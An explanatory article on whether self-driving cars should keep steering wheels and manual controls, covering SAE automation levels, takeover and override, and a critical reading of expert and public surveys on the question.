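# Steering wheels and manual override in self-driving cars: what experts prefer and why

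## What a steering wheel is for in a car that drives itself

A self-driving car is a road vehicle whose hardware and software, which engineers call the automated driving system, can do all of the driving for at least part of a trip. Many such cars are ordinary models with added sensors and computers, and they keep the steering wheel, accelerator and brake pedal (the manual controls). Google, Zoox and Tesla have each designed a car without a steering wheel. Experts disagree about which design is better, probably in part because they have different uses of the wheel in mind. People want a steering wheel for several purposes, and only some of them involve an emergency.

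Most of the vocabulary comes from SAE International, an association of engineers that writes standards for the vehicle industry. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016, defines the driving task, the levels of automation and the roles people can have in or around the car. The current revision (2026) has plainer short descriptions of the levels. J3016 is a classification and imposes no requirements, so a car can fit the definition of a level and still be dangerous.

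### The driving task and the levels

Driving takes three sorts of effort. Strategic effort means deciding whether to go, when and where. Tactical effort means handling the car in traffic: choosing a speed, checking mirrors, deciding to overtake. Operational effort means making split-second corrections to steering, braking and acceleration. J3016 defines the driving task as the tactical and operational parts, including watching the road and responding to whatever is on it. Under that definition, someone who types in an address and lets the car do the rest has made a strategic decision but is not driving.

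The levels sort automation by how much of this task the system does and by who must act when it cannot go on.

| Level | Who does the driving task | Who acts when the system cannot continue | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Person | Person | Not applicable |
| 1 | Person, while the system either steers or manages speed | Person | Limited conditions |
| 2 | System steers and manages speed; person watches the road and supervises constantly | Person | Limited conditions |
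| 3 | System | Person, after an alert or an obvious breakdown | Limited conditions |
| 4 | System | System | Limited conditions |
| 5 | System | System | Wherever a typically skilled person could reasonably drive |

The most important distinction here is between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 system cannot recognise every hazard, so the person is still the driver, even with both hands in their lap. According to SAE International's chart of the levels (2021), they must supervise constantly. At Level 3 the person must drive only when the system requests it, and at Levels 4 and 5 they have no such duty.

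"Limited conditions" vary widely between systems. Engineers call them the operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather, hours and areas for which the maker designed the system. One system might work only in freeway traffic jams in fair weather, and another only on a military base in daylight below 25 mph. A higher level does not make a system better, because an airport shuttle on a walled-off track can be Level 4 with fairly modest technology, while a Level 3 system on open roads in bad weather has to handle much harder driving.

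Levels also apply to features, not whole cars. The same car might offer adaptive cruise control (which keeps a gap to the car in front) at Level 1, a traffic jam feature at Level 3 and automatic valet parking at Level 4. The manufacturer assigns the level according to what it intended the feature to do, and SAE International holds that no set of tests could conclusively verify it. The level describes the role the design gives a person, so someone who falls asleep while a Level 3 feature is driving is still classified as the person who will respond to an alert. Whether people can fill that role is a separate, empirical question.

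### When the system cannot go on

An automated driving system may have to give up the driving task because something breaks or because the car is about to leave the conditions it was designed for. The response is called the fallback, and the levels of automation differ mainly in who performs it.

Suppose a radar sensor fails in a Level 3 car. The system detects the fault and issues a takeover request, a signal that a person must resume driving. (The term is "request to intervene" in J3016 and "transition demand" in some rules.) The system keeps driving for at least several seconds, perhaps slowing down, while the person gets ready. The person then either drives on or stops the car. If the problem is instead a crash scene blocking the freeway, the person may steer around it and continue the trip.

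In a Level 4 car the system does this work itself. It might switch on the hazard lights, pull onto the shoulder, park and summon help. The result is a minimal risk condition, which the 2021 edition defines as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. Depending on the failure and the road, the car may leave the traffic lanes, return to its depot or stop in its own lane. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) published a critique of the term as ambiguous. A car stopped in the middle lane of a freeway may have reached its minimal risk condition, but somebody still has to move it.

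Some Level 3 cars can also pull over by themselves in certain conditions, such as when there is a clear shoulder beside them. They remain Level 3 because they cannot do so in every case. If the person never responds, or if a Level 4 system loses both its main and its backup power, a separate function of the vehicle may brake it to a controlled stop wherever it is. J3016 does not include this function in its levels because the automated driving system has already switched off or failed by then.

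### Having a steering wheel and needing a driver

You can't tell whether a car needs a driver by whether it has a steering wheel. Rezaei and Caulfield (2021) point out in *Safety of autonomous vehicles*, a survey of transport professionals, that Level 4 and Level 5 cars may or may not have manual controls. J3016 allows for Level 4 and 5 cars that a person can also drive for whole trips, cars whose controls do not work in normal service, and cars with no controls.

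A private car with a Level 4 freeway feature needs a steering wheel because its owner must drive it to and from the freeway. While the feature is running, the owner is a passenger, even in the driver's seat, and may sleep. A vehicle can also need a human driver in reserve but no steering wheel. Since 2021 the definitions have allowed a Level 3 vehicle with nobody at the controls on board, provided that a person elsewhere is ready to drive it over a data link.

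SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018) avoided the phrase "driverless vehicle" because people used it for any car with some automation, including cars that need a driver. The phrase is useful in a narrower sense, for a car operating with nobody on board responsible for driving it, whether or not it has a steering wheel.

*Handover* is the general term for passing control between car and person, in either direction. A *takeover* happens when a person resumes driving because the car has signalled that they must. An *override* happens when a person takes control on their own judgment, without such a signal. An argument that supports takeover may not support override, because in a takeover the system has detected a problem, while in an override a person believes the system has missed one.

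### Five uses of manual controls

| Use | Who acts | Speed | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover on request | The person in the driver's seat of a Level 3 car | Whatever the traffic is doing, up to freeway speed | At least several seconds, while the system keeps driving |
| Override at will | Anyone who can reach working controls | Any | Whatever the danger leaves, with no warning |
| Driving where the system does not work | The owner or another licensed driver | Normal road speeds | Usually ample, often starting from a parked car |
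| Moving a stopped car | Company staff, police, a bystander or a remote driver | Standstill to low speed | Usually minutes; less in fast traffic |
| Supervision by a test driver | A trained driver working for the developer | Any | No warning, but the driver watches throughout |

J3016 sets no speeds for these jobs; they follow from where each one arises.

Most people think of the steering wheel as a way to take over when the car asks, a role that belongs to Level 3. A Level 4 car may also alert the person in the driver's seat that its freeway feature is about to end. J3016 does not count this alert as a request to intervene, because the car will stop by itself if the person ignores it.

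At Level 3, the system must give up control when the person wants to drive, because the person may feel a fault that the system does not monitor, such as a broken suspension part or a burst tyre. A Level 3 car therefore needs its controls for override as well as for takeover. At Levels 4 and 5, the system may delay the handover. It may release the steering gradually in a tight curve, or keep control in a fast convoy with small gaps between cars until it has left the convoy. J3016 also lets the designer rule out human driving altogether at these levels. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*, a carmakers' guide, is stricter and describes Level 4 as a level at which the driver "is not allowed to intervene".

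The ordinary reason a private buyer would want a steering wheel is to drive where the system does not work, such as on a track to a cabin, in a snowstorm, or in a country the system has no maps for. This has little to do with rescue. Only a Level 5 car would remove this need, and people who sometimes want to drive for its own sake would still have a use for the wheel.

Moving a stopped car is slow work, and it doesn't have to involve a steering wheel. A person can help from a distance in two ways, which J3016 calls remote assistance and remote driving. In remote assistance, the person advises the system, which does the driving. For example, a car that has stopped in front of a large object may send its camera view to an assistant, who sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. In remote driving, a person steers and brakes in real time over a data link, for example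 to bring a broken-down delivery vehicle back to its yard. Companies and journalists often use "remote assistance" for both.

A test driver uses the controls much as an overriding passenger would, but is trained and paid to watch the car. SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing* (2020) covers that training. A prototype that its maker designed for Level 4 is still Level 4 when a test driver supervises the whole drive. A steering wheel in a test car is therefore weak evidence that the finished product needs one.

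### Four awkward cases

Božović (2026), in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation*, classifies the robotaxis of Waymo, Google's sister company, as Level 4. A Level 4 taxi built on an ordinary car has a steering wheel that passengers may not touch. It does none of the five jobs for them, but the company's staff can use it to test the car, drive it around the depot or collect it after a breakdown. People who favour steering wheels so that passengers can save themselves would not get that from this car, even though it would match their answer to a survey question about just "a steering wheel".

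The owner of a **private Level 3 car** needs the controls for takeover, for override and for every road where the system does not work. A car's label may not show whether it is Level 3. Walford (2026) reports in *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ* that General Motors plans an "eyes-off" system, first for an updated 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ. "Eyes-off" could describe Level 3 or Level 4, depending on whether the design relies on the person to respond. Legal liability does not determine the level either. Huang (2026) reports in *China shifts autonomous driving liability to automakers in draft traffic law* that China appears inclined to make the carmaker liable while a Level 3 system is active, but the person in the seat would still have to answer a takeover request.

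**A car with only a stop button.** J3016 describes an emergency lever that passengers can use to demand a stop. The system then pulls the car over if it can, or stops it in its path if it can't. This falls short of an override because the passenger never drives, and the system decides how to stop. A stop button helps when stopping is the right response, but it doesn't let a passenger steer away from something or move a car that has already stopped.

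A car may have no manual controls in the usual sense and still let staff drive it at low speed from a touchscreen. J3016 would class a technician who sits inside and steers with the screen as a remote driver, because the term covers anyone who operates the car from somewhere other than a conventional driving position. The touchscreen is for moving a car that has stopped, and the low speed makes it useless for takeover or override in traffic. A company could fit one and still hold that nobody should ever take control of the moving car.

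### The two positions

A Level 3 system relies on someone in the driver's seat to take over when needed, so there is little dispute about keeping the controls. The debate is about Levels 4 and 5.

People who would keep the controls argue that automation fails and that manual controls are a last line of defence cars already have. Michael Nees, a psychologist at Lafayette College, argued in 2015 in the World Economic Forum's *Can cars ever really be driverless?* that even a low failure rate produces many failures across hundreds of millions of vehicles, and that no company can give every car its own team of engineers. Designers cannot list all of those failures beforehand. A person on board may notice that the car is heading into floodwater or has misread a police officer's signal, and can use a steering wheel to respond. Without one, that person can at most press a stop button, if the car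 has one, and stopping may not be the right response. Manual controls also let people drive the car outside the conditions its automation can handle, and let anyone nearby move it if it is blocking a road.

People who would remove steering wheels doubt that passengers make a good backup. Someone with no duty to watch the road will be reading or asleep, and will have a second or two to judge a situation that the system has tracked from the start. Nees, who wants to keep people involved, concedes that they are poorly suited to monitoring a machine. A steering wheel also lets a frightened, drunk or mistaken passenger interrupt a system that was handling the hazard correctly, and J3016 allows for designs that bar people from performing the fallback to reduce crash risk. If there is a wheel, the maker may also come to rely on a human backup and put less work into making the car fail safely. On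 this view, a car that needs its passengers to take over is not ready to carry them. Once it is ready, trained staff can move it whenever a human still needs to.

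## What surveys of experts found

The survey by Rezaei and Caulfield bears most directly on this dispute. In 2019 they asked 185 transport professionals which kind of self-driving car they would support. A car with a steering wheel and some manual controls got 96 votes (51.9%), a car without a steering wheel got 83 (44.9%), and six people (3.2%) supported neither. (The paper's conclusion gives 41.9% for the car without a steering wheel, but 83 out of 185 is 44.9%, the figure in its results.) "Experts prefer a steering wheel" is not a very good summary of these numbers, because the lead is small, not all of the respondents were experts on automated cars, and the question was not about a steering wheel alone.

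### Who answered

Rezaei and Caulfield found most of their respondents through LinkedIn groups for people in transport. They sent about 5,000 emails and LinkedIn messages themselves, without automation, and got 301 responses. They kept only people who had completed the questionnaire and were experts in transport, which they took to include engineering, modelling, planning, environment, policy, economics and psychology. They also removed 13 responses from people who worked for authorities, because they thought these added little to a statistical paper. That left 77 academics and 108 people in the private sector. About 63% lived in Europe, and 43% had ten years of experience or less.

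This selection may well have affected the answer. The questionnaire listed computer, electronic and mechanical engineering as separate fields of expertise, so a software engineer who writes code for automated driving systems could easily have fallen outside the sample, while a bus network planner was included. Road authorities, which have to deal with cars that stop in traffic, are also missing. Rezaei and Caulfield acknowledge that specialists were hard to find. They call their respondents professionals rather than experts, and warn that not all of them knew automated cars and their safety well. They would have liked to run further rounds, in which respondents could see each other's opinions and revise their own, but getting answers for one round had already been difficult.

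### What the question asked

Respondents chose which type of autonomous vehicle (AV) they would support "if the emergence of AVs was inevitable". The options were "An AV with steering wheel and some manual control systems", "A Fully Autonomous AV without a steering wheel" and "None".

This wording combines having a steering wheel with letting passengers use it. Someone who wanted a steering wheel only so that a mechanic could move a broken-down car had to tick the same box as someone who wanted passengers to be able to take control at 70 mph. The words "Fully Autonomous" also appear only beside the car without a steering wheel, which could suggest that the other car is less capable. Rezaei and Caulfield meant both cars to be Level 5, so the remaining reasons for a steering wheel are to override the car, to move it when it has stopped, and to enjoy driving. The question as printed gives no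 level, so it is unclear how many respondents had Level 5 in mind.

Later, the paper paraphrases the survey question inaccurately. It says respondents chose the car they considered safer and would therefore recommend, and that the car with a steering wheel had "manual override control systems" that let the driver take over at any time and in any condition. The printed question mentions neither safety nor override, so anyone who cites the survey as evidence that professionals consider override safer is relying on the paraphrase.

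None of the listed questions was about why people chose one car over the other. Rezaei and Caulfield offer their own explanation, which is that people wanted the steering wheel because it would give a driver more chance of taking control in time, and because humans react to the unexpected better than machines do. Some of the other answers make the point about reactions doubtful. On a separate question about technical worries, people could tick any number of four boxes.

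| Technical worry | People who ticked it | Share of the 185 |
|---|---|---|
| The car misunderstands surrounding objects, such as people and animals | 131 | 71% |
| Sensors fail or the system shuts down | 96 | 52% |
| The car is worse than a human driver at quick reactions | 28 | 15% |
| Factory settings limit how the car drives | 23 | 12% |

The paper's figure of 47.1% for misunderstood objects understates how common the worry was, because it is a share of all 278 ticks, not of people. Even if all 28 people who worried about quick reactions had chosen the steering wheel, they would make up less than a third of the people who chose it. The most common worry, misunderstood objects, is a better argument for override, because a car that has misread what is in front of it may not issue a takeover request, and a person would have to notice the mistake unprompted. But the paper doesn't break down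 these worries by choice of car, so this too is a guess about what people were thinking.

Whether respondents wanted a steering wheel may also have depended on when the car would be built, which the question didn't let them specify. Asked for their overall opinion, 106 of the 185 said that self-driving cars needed a lot more investigation and preparation before going on public roads. Only 18 had no concern, and two opposed the cars under any conditions. But 126 expected the cars to reduce the number of accidents at least moderately. Someone with both of these views might want a steering wheel in a car built next year but see no use for one in a finished product twenty years later.

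### How close the vote was

Rezaei and Caulfield report a chi-square statistic of 76.7 for the choice of car, with a p-value that rounds to zero, and take this as a sign that the responses are valid. A chi-square test measures how far the observed counts are from those a hypothesis predicts. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if the hypothesis is true. A small p-value is evidence against the hypothesis, but it can't show that survey responses are valid.

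The test's null hypothesis is that the three answers were equally popular, with about 61.7 of the 185 people choosing each. For each answer, the test squares the difference between the actual and predicted counts and divides by the predicted count. The 96 votes for a steering wheel contribute 19.1 to the total, the 83 votes against contribute 7.4, and the six votes for neither contribute 50.3. About two-thirds of the statistic therefore comes from how few people chose "None". The test rules out a three-way tie but does not show whether professionals favour a steering wheel.

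A better test is to exclude the six people who chose neither and check whether chance could explain the 96 to 83 result if professionals were evenly divided. The difference is 13 votes, and its standard deviation under an even split is √179, or about 13.4. This gives a z-score of about 0.97 and a p-value of about 0.33, so if professionals were evenly divided, about one random sample in three would show a gap at least this wide. If seven of the 96 had chosen the other car, it would have led 90 to 89. Among 179 people, the vote would have had to be about 103 to 76 to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance.

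These calculations treat the survey as a random sample, which is a generous assumption. Few of the many people contacted replied, and those who did may differ from those who didn't, which no formula can correct for. The results are best read as a roughly even split among these professionals.

### Worry about safety and the steering wheel

The survey provides firmer evidence on who chose which car. Rezaei and Caulfield compared respondents' choices with their answers to a yes-or-no question about whether safety was the most significant concern about self-driving cars.

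| Is safety the most significant concern? | Steering wheel | No steering wheel | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 52 | 29 | 4 | 85 |
| No | 44 | 54 | 2 | 100 |
| All | 96 | 83 | 6 | 185 |

Among people who put safety first, 61.2% chose the steering wheel, compared with 44.0% of the rest. The p-value for the whole table is 0.021, so chance alone would rarely produce a pattern this strong. The odds of choosing the steering wheel were 52 to 29 (1.79) among people who put safety first and 44 to 54 (0.81) among the rest, which gives an odds ratio of 2.2. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.2 to 4.0, so the link is probably real but could be anywhere from slight to strong.

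The yes-or-no question was whether safety was the *most* significant concern, so a person who worried more about hacking or legal liability could answer no and still worry a good deal about crashes. In their results, however, Rezaei and Caulfield describe the 100 people who answered no as believing that safety is not a substantial concern.

Their conclusion has a similar problem. They write that the 51.9% who chose a steering wheel had concerns about trusting a car without one, but 44 of those 96 people did not put safety first. They also suggest that some professionals think a steering wheel makes a car less safe. Their evidence is a 2018 Tesla crash, which is not a survey finding, and the fact that 29 of the 83 people who chose the car without a steering wheel put safety first. Those 29 may have thought human intervention was dangerous, or they may just have worried about self-driving cars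 in general. Both views of the steering wheel are reasonable, but this questionnaire can't show how many people held either.

### A ratio ten times too large

Professionals who were worried but interested in trying a self-driving car were less likely to believe that cars without a steering wheel would operate safely, with a ratio of about 0.58. Rezaei and Caulfield mistakenly write that this group was 5.79 times more likely to believe it, which makes the divide seem much sharper.

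The number comes from a multinomial logistic regression, which estimates how people's characteristics change the odds that they give one answer rather than another. The answers here are overall opinions about self-driving cars, each compared with having no concern. The characteristics are years of experience, academic or private-sector work, and the type of car the person supported. Each characteristic has a coefficient, β, and raising e (about 2.718) to the power of β gives an odds ratio, so a negative coefficient always gives an odds ratio below 1.

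For the opinion "worried but would like to try", the coefficients and odds ratios are as follows.

| Car supported | β | Odds ratio as printed | Odds ratio calculated from β |
|---|---|---|---|
| With steering wheel | −16.010 | 1.114 | 1.114 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Without steering wheel | −16.556 | 6.455 | 6.455 × 10⁻⁸ |

Both coefficients are negative, so neither printed ratio can be right. Statistical software usually writes very small numbers in the form 1.114E-7 and 6.455E-8, and the printed table seems to omit the exponents. Rezaei and Caulfield divided 6.455 by 1.114 and got 5.79. With the exponents restored, the division gives 0.58. Subtracting the coefficients gives the same result, because −16.556 minus −16.010 is −0.546, and e to that power is 0.58.

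Among professionals with the same experience in the same sector, the odds of being worried but keen to try a self-driving car, rather than having no concern at all, were 0.58 times as high for supporters of a car without a steering wheel as for supporters of a car with one. Supporters of the car without a steering wheel therefore leaned more towards having no concern, which is unsurprising given the link with worry about safety.

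If 0.58 were the only evidence, I would not put much weight on it either, because only 61 people gave one of the two opinions it compares and the paper has no margin of error for it.

The very large negative coefficients arise because the model compares each of the two main groups with the six people who chose neither car. Almost certainly none of those six had "no concern", which pushes the estimates towards minus infinity. The tiny p-values beside them apply to that comparison, not to the difference between the two main groups.

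The paper's conclusion uses the same model to claim that professionals with 10 to 20 years of experience were more likely than those with over 20 years to trust a car without a steering wheel. The model can't support this, because it treats experience and choice of car as separate influences on a person's overall opinion and doesn't estimate the effect of one on the other. Even for overall opinion, the differences between those two experience groups could easily be due to chance (p = 0.35 for "worried but would like to try" and p = 0.89 for "more research needed").

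### Asking about intervention itself

Tennant, Stares and colleagues (2022), in *Driverless Futures?*, came closer to asking whether a person should be able to intervene. In December 2021 and January 2022, they gave people with a professional or personal interest in self-driving vehicles (SDVs) a shortened version of a questionnaire written for the public. Eighty people completed the core questions, and 73 of them also answered the rest, which included four statements about human control. The questionnaire defined SDVs as vehicles designed to drive on some or all ordinary roads without a human operator, which covers Levels 4 and 5.

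| Statement, to agree or disagree with | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| "SDVs should always drive themselves without needing or allowing intervention from a human driver" | Any human part in the driving |
| As a rider, I would want the option of taking over whenever I felt I could do so more safely | Override |
| Riders might react too slowly if the moving vehicle asked them to take control | Takeover |
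| I would gladly leave the driving to the vehicle and put the time to better use | Being a passenger |

Only the statement in quotation marks is in its original wording; the others are paraphrases. It is also the hardest to interpret, because "needing or allowing" combines two ideas. An engineer who thinks a car should never need a human but should still allow one to step in has to disagree with the whole statement. Tennant and colleagues draw no separate conclusion about experts from it.

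The override statement is clearer, and the experts were divided on it. Most of those who worked on developing the technology, whom Tennant and colleagues call technical experts, were sceptical of people taking over for safety's sake. The other experts answered more like the public, who mostly wanted people to keep some control. The two groups of experts seldom differed much elsewhere in the survey.

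Tennant and colleagues suggest that the technical experts may have had in mind research on the dangers of Level 3. If so, they were applying a finding about takeover to override. The dangers at Level 3 arise when a car prompts someone who has stopped paying attention to take over, whereas a person who overrides the car has at least been looking at the road. There are other grounds for scepticism, though, since the statement is about what a rider *feels* they could handle more safely, and an engineer may doubt that riders judge this well.

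Most of the experts worried that riders would react too slowly when taking over, and this worry was more common among them than among the public. The experts were also more willing than the public to let the vehicle drive while they did something else. These answers are compatible, since someone who plans to read during the trip has good reason to doubt that they could take the wheel at short notice.

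The technical experts also tended to see the person on board as a passenger in other respects. About two-thirds of them rejected the idea that occupants should have a driver's legal duties after a collision. But the experts as a whole did not think self-driving vehicles were close to perfect. While 36% thought the vehicles would cope well with the varied behaviour of pedestrians crossing the road, 42% thought they would struggle. Only 31%, though, thought a lack of human common sense would limit how well the vehicles drove. Experts who expected the vehicles to make mistakes may still have doubted that a passenger would correct them.

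It is uncertain how far these results apply beyond the sample. Tennant and colleagues call it a convenience sample of people they knew and people who responded to posts on two Reddit forums. Of the 73 people who answered every question, 31 came from the forums. Nearly 90% of the 80 respondents were men, and 35 described themselves as interested observers, in some cases alongside another role. Only 37 were technical experts, so a majority of them could be as few as 19 people. Even in a random sample of 37, the margin of error would be about 16 percentage points either way. Another limitation is that 29 of the 80 worked on the technology for a company. They probably know more than most about what the cars can do, but they also have an interest in cars that work without the customer's help.

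These results do not contradict the 96 votes for a steering wheel. Rezaei and Caulfield asked transport professionals which car they would support, while Tennant and colleagues asked people closer to the technology what a rider should be able to do. A person could consistently want to keep the steering wheel for moving the car after a breakdown and oppose a rider grabbing it on the freeway. Neither survey included a question about stopped cars.

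### Experts who took the driver for granted

Some of the older work started from the assumption that somebody would be in the driver's seat. In April and May 2015, twelve researchers in human factors, the study of how people and machines work together, were interviewed about automated driving. They said that a car at any level up to Level 4 should keep its driver informed about what it can do and what it is currently doing, and should make the change between automated and manual driving safe. This advice on designing handovers suits a private car with a Level 4 freeway feature but doesn't apply to a taxi with no driver's seat. Interviews with twelve people can show which problems specialists see, but not what share of the profession would keep a steering wheel.

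A survey by the engineers' association IEEE in the same year made a similar assumption, that a driverless car would have controls for a human to use. Autocar Professional's *Concerns over safety, trust in tech are major hurdles for driverless cars* (2015) reports that IEEE asked experts and its own social media followers how the car should hand back control to a human, so respondents could not answer that it should have no controls. Among the experts, 65% favoured a visual signal, 59% a sound, 50% a spoken command and 48% something the driver could feel, such as a vibration. Respondents could evidently choose more than one.

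The experts in that survey were cautious about the technology. Safety was the main concern for 63% of them, and trust in the technology for another 16%. When asked how comfortable they would be with a driverless vehicle collecting their children, on a scale from 1 to 5, 70.8% gave a 3 or lower, compared with 59.7% of the social media followers. Because 3 is the middle of the scale, some of these respondents may have been neutral rather than uncomfortable. Still, people who know more about these cars may not always be more relaxed about them. Unease about a driverless car also doesn't imply a preference for a steering wheel, which would be of little use to a child travelling alone.

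### A forecast for 2035

IEEE had published a result that sounded very different the year before. According to The Auto Channel's *IEEE Survey Reveals Mass-produced Cars Will Not Have Steering Wheels, Gas/Brake Pedals* (2014), most respondents believed that steering wheels and pedals would disappear from mass-produced cars by 2035. They expected rearview mirrors, horns and emergency brakes to disappear by 2030. The more than 200 respondents were recruited at a conference on intelligent vehicles in Dearborn, Michigan, and through an email to members of an IEEE society for transport technology. They included researchers, practitioners and people from government agencies, but also university students.

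IEEE asked in which year each piece of equipment would disappear, so the answers were predictions, not preferences. A respondent could name 2035 and still think the change a terrible idea. The question also seems to have assumed that the equipment would disappear eventually. Respondents ranked legal liability, policymakers and consumer acceptance as bigger obstacles to driverless cars than cost, infrastructure or the technology itself, so their predictions depended at least as much on guesses about law and public opinion as on engineering knowledge. The answers were similar at every level of experience. IEEE took this to mean that time in the field made no difference to people's insight, but it could equally mean that even the most experienced respondents had little basis for their predictions.

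The 2035 forecast has about nine years left. Arab News' *Musk launches steering-wheel-free taxi service* (2026) reports that Tesla has introduced a taxi service in Austin, Texas, with Cybercabs that have no steering wheel or brake pedal. One taxi service is still far from the general disappearance that the respondents predicted. Expert forecasts in this field also tend to change. In *Where to next?*, a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, industry experts expected large-scale global rollout of robotaxis in 2030, a year later than in the firm's 2023 survey, and moved city pilots of Level 4 private cars from 2030 to 2032.

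### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

No expert survey published in 2025 or 2026 appears to ask whether a self-driving car should keep its steering wheel. A new survey would be useful because the professionals who voted in 2019 had to imagine the car, while experts today could draw on experience with driverless taxis that carry passengers.

Recent studies have consulted relevant experts, but about other subjects. *Towards Developing Socially Compliant Automated Vehicles* (2025) draws on 90 experts from 29 countries, of whom 35 were developing automated vehicles, eight were testing automated driving functions and three were qualified safety or test drivers. This group was better placed to assess human control than the respondents to either survey on that subject, but the study is about how automated vehicles should behave towards other road users. *Scenarios for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles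 in Europe* (2025) uses interviews with people from start-ups, a carmaker, a transport company, a trade association and a research organisation about how quickly the vehicles would spread.

Claims Journal's *Misuse of Driver-Assistance Systems Biggest Risk to Road Safety, Survey Finds* (2026) reports on a survey financed by the brake maker Brembo, which found that misuse of these systems was the biggest risk to road safety. Driver-assistance systems need a driver to supervise the car, so the finding is about people relying on them too much. It counts against the idea that a person with a steering wheel will reliably watch the road, but it gives no reason to remove the wheel from a car that needs a driver.

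The experts in the McKinsey survey expected robotaxis, rather than privately owned cars, to be the first commercial use of Level 4. Owners have uses for the controls that taxi passengers don't, so a future survey that asks about steering wheels in "an AV" would leave respondents to decide which kind of car the question is about.

Overdrive's *Driverless-truck tech* reports a trade magazine's poll of truckers who own their vehicles, which separated two reasons for keeping controls in highly automated trucks. Some wanted the controls as a failsafe, and another 7% wanted them simply to protect truckers' work. The respondents were working drivers with a stake in the outcome, not experts on automation.

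## Control and trust: what a steering wheel does for the person on board

Transport professionals split almost evenly over the steering wheel in 2019, but large majorities of the public say they would want to be able to drive a self-driving car themselves. Some want to be able to take over if the automation fails, and others would want to drive even if it never failed. A steering wheel may also matter to people who never touch it, because it can change how safe they feel and whether they get into the car.

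### Three senses of control

Control can mean *actual control* (being able to change what the car does), *perceived control* (believing that one can), or *authority* (having the right to decide). A person on board may have one without the others.

| Person on board | Actual control | Perceived control | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner awake in a private Level 4 car with working controls | Yes, though the system may delay the handover | Yes | Yes |
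| The same owner asleep | None until they wake | Perhaps enough to let them fall asleep | Yes |
| Passenger in a taxi with a steering wheel that passengers may not touch | Little or none | Depends on what they believe about the wheel | None over the driving |
| Passenger in a car with only a stop button | Over stopping | Over stopping, and perhaps more than the button delivers | Over stopping |

Evidence that passengers react too slowly bears on how much control a steering wheel actually gives them. The wheel may still reassure them, and the evidence doesn't settle who should have authority over the car. Adults have the right to make many decisions for themselves, even badly, but a driver's bad decisions also put other people at risk, so drivers' authority has always been limited.

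### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour. People tend to rely on automation they trust, but a driver may trust a system and not bother to switch it on, and someone with no other way home may get into a taxi they don't trust.

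Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Over-trust exceeds that level, and under-trust, which Lee and See call distrust, falls below it. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* showed over-trust when they failed to step in after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills showed under-trust when they rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. In a car, over-trust can lead a driver to stop supervising a system that needs supervision. Under-trust can lead a passenger to grab the wheel when the system is working properly, or to refuse a ride that would have been safer than driving. A steering wheel that made everyone trust the car more would be an improvement only where the car's abilities justified the extra trust.

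Trust can also be too coarse. Lee and See say trust has low resolution when a large change in what a machine can do produces only a small change in trust. They say it has functional specificity when it attaches to one function or mode. For example, a passenger might trust a car on a dry freeway but not in snow.

Lee and See quote a widely used definition by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, which describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party whether or not one can monitor or control it. By that definition, someone who will board a self-driving car only if it has a steering wheel doesn't trust the car. They may be trusting their own reactions more.

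### What people say they want

The most lopsided result comes from a University of Michigan survey, *Motorists' Preferences for Different Levels of Vehicle Automation* (2016). In April 2016, Schoettle and Sivak asked 618 licensed US drivers whether a completely self-driving vehicle should still have a steering wheel and pedals "(or some other controls) to enable a driver to take control if desired". Of these, 94.5% said yes, compared with 96.2% the year before. Age and gender made hardly any difference. The definition respondents saw, reproduced in the University of Michigan's *Vehicle automation*, describes a vehicle that controls everything critical to safety and can even travel empty, so they can't have been thinking of a car that needs a driver.

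The 94.5% shows how many people would accept manual controls, but not how much they value them. The question included no drawbacks, such as a higher price, lost space or the danger of another passenger misusing the controls, and few people turn down an option with no stated drawbacks. A joystick would also count as "some other controls".

*Despite Autonomous Vehicle Intrigue, Americans Still Crave Control Behind The Wheel* (2016), from the US car valuation company Kelley Blue Book, reports that 80% of more than 2,200 US residents aged 12 to 64 believed people should always have the option to drive themselves. Mukherjee's Fortune article *American Drivers Still Have Plenty of Concerns About Self-Driving Cars* (2016) reported this as 80% wanting to be able to take manual control of a driverless car. But the survey question was closer to one about a right to drive. A person can think driving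 should stay legal without wanting to drive, and keeping ordinary cars on the road would satisfy that person even if every self-driving car came without a steering wheel.

According to Kelley Blue Book's *Autonomous Vehicle Awareness Rising, Acceptance Declining, According to Cox Automotive Mobility Study* (2018), 84% of 1,250 US consumers wanted the option to drive themselves even in a self-driving vehicle, and 16% would be comfortable without it.

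Almost none of these people had seen the car they were judging. By early 2026, driverless taxis were carrying the public in several US cities. *America meets the self-driving car*, by Batur and Pendyala, reports a survey of 8,567 US adults from that February and March, in which 74% somewhat or strongly agreed that they want to be able to take control manually if something goes wrong. This is well below 94.5%, but it isn't good evidence of a decline, because the 2026 scale had a neutral middle answer and the Michigan question allowed only yes or no.

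Car buyers may reject a self-driving car that has no steering wheel. In McKinsey's *Hands off*, 51% of car buyers could see themselves switching to a fully autonomous vehicle, but only 19% were open to one without a manual driving option. The other 32% would switch if they could still drive. On those figures, a carmaker that left out the steering wheel would lose more than 60% of its potential customers for fully autonomous vehicles.

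### Does a steering wheel lead to trust?

Some people who would keep manual controls think they help build trust. They argue that people fear what they cannot stop, and that a steering wheel removes this fear. They say people then use the car and, through that experience, come to trust it with good reason.

People happily ride in things they cannot stop, so a lack of control can't be the whole reason they are uneasy about self-driving cars. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) draws on yearly representative surveys of about 2,000 US drivers, who were asked how comfortable they would be with full automation in several kinds of transport. They were most comfortable with it in subways and trains, although a subway passenger has no more control than a robotaxi passenger. Comfort with automated subways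 and trains also rose over the period, while it fell for private cars, rental cars, robotaxis and buses.

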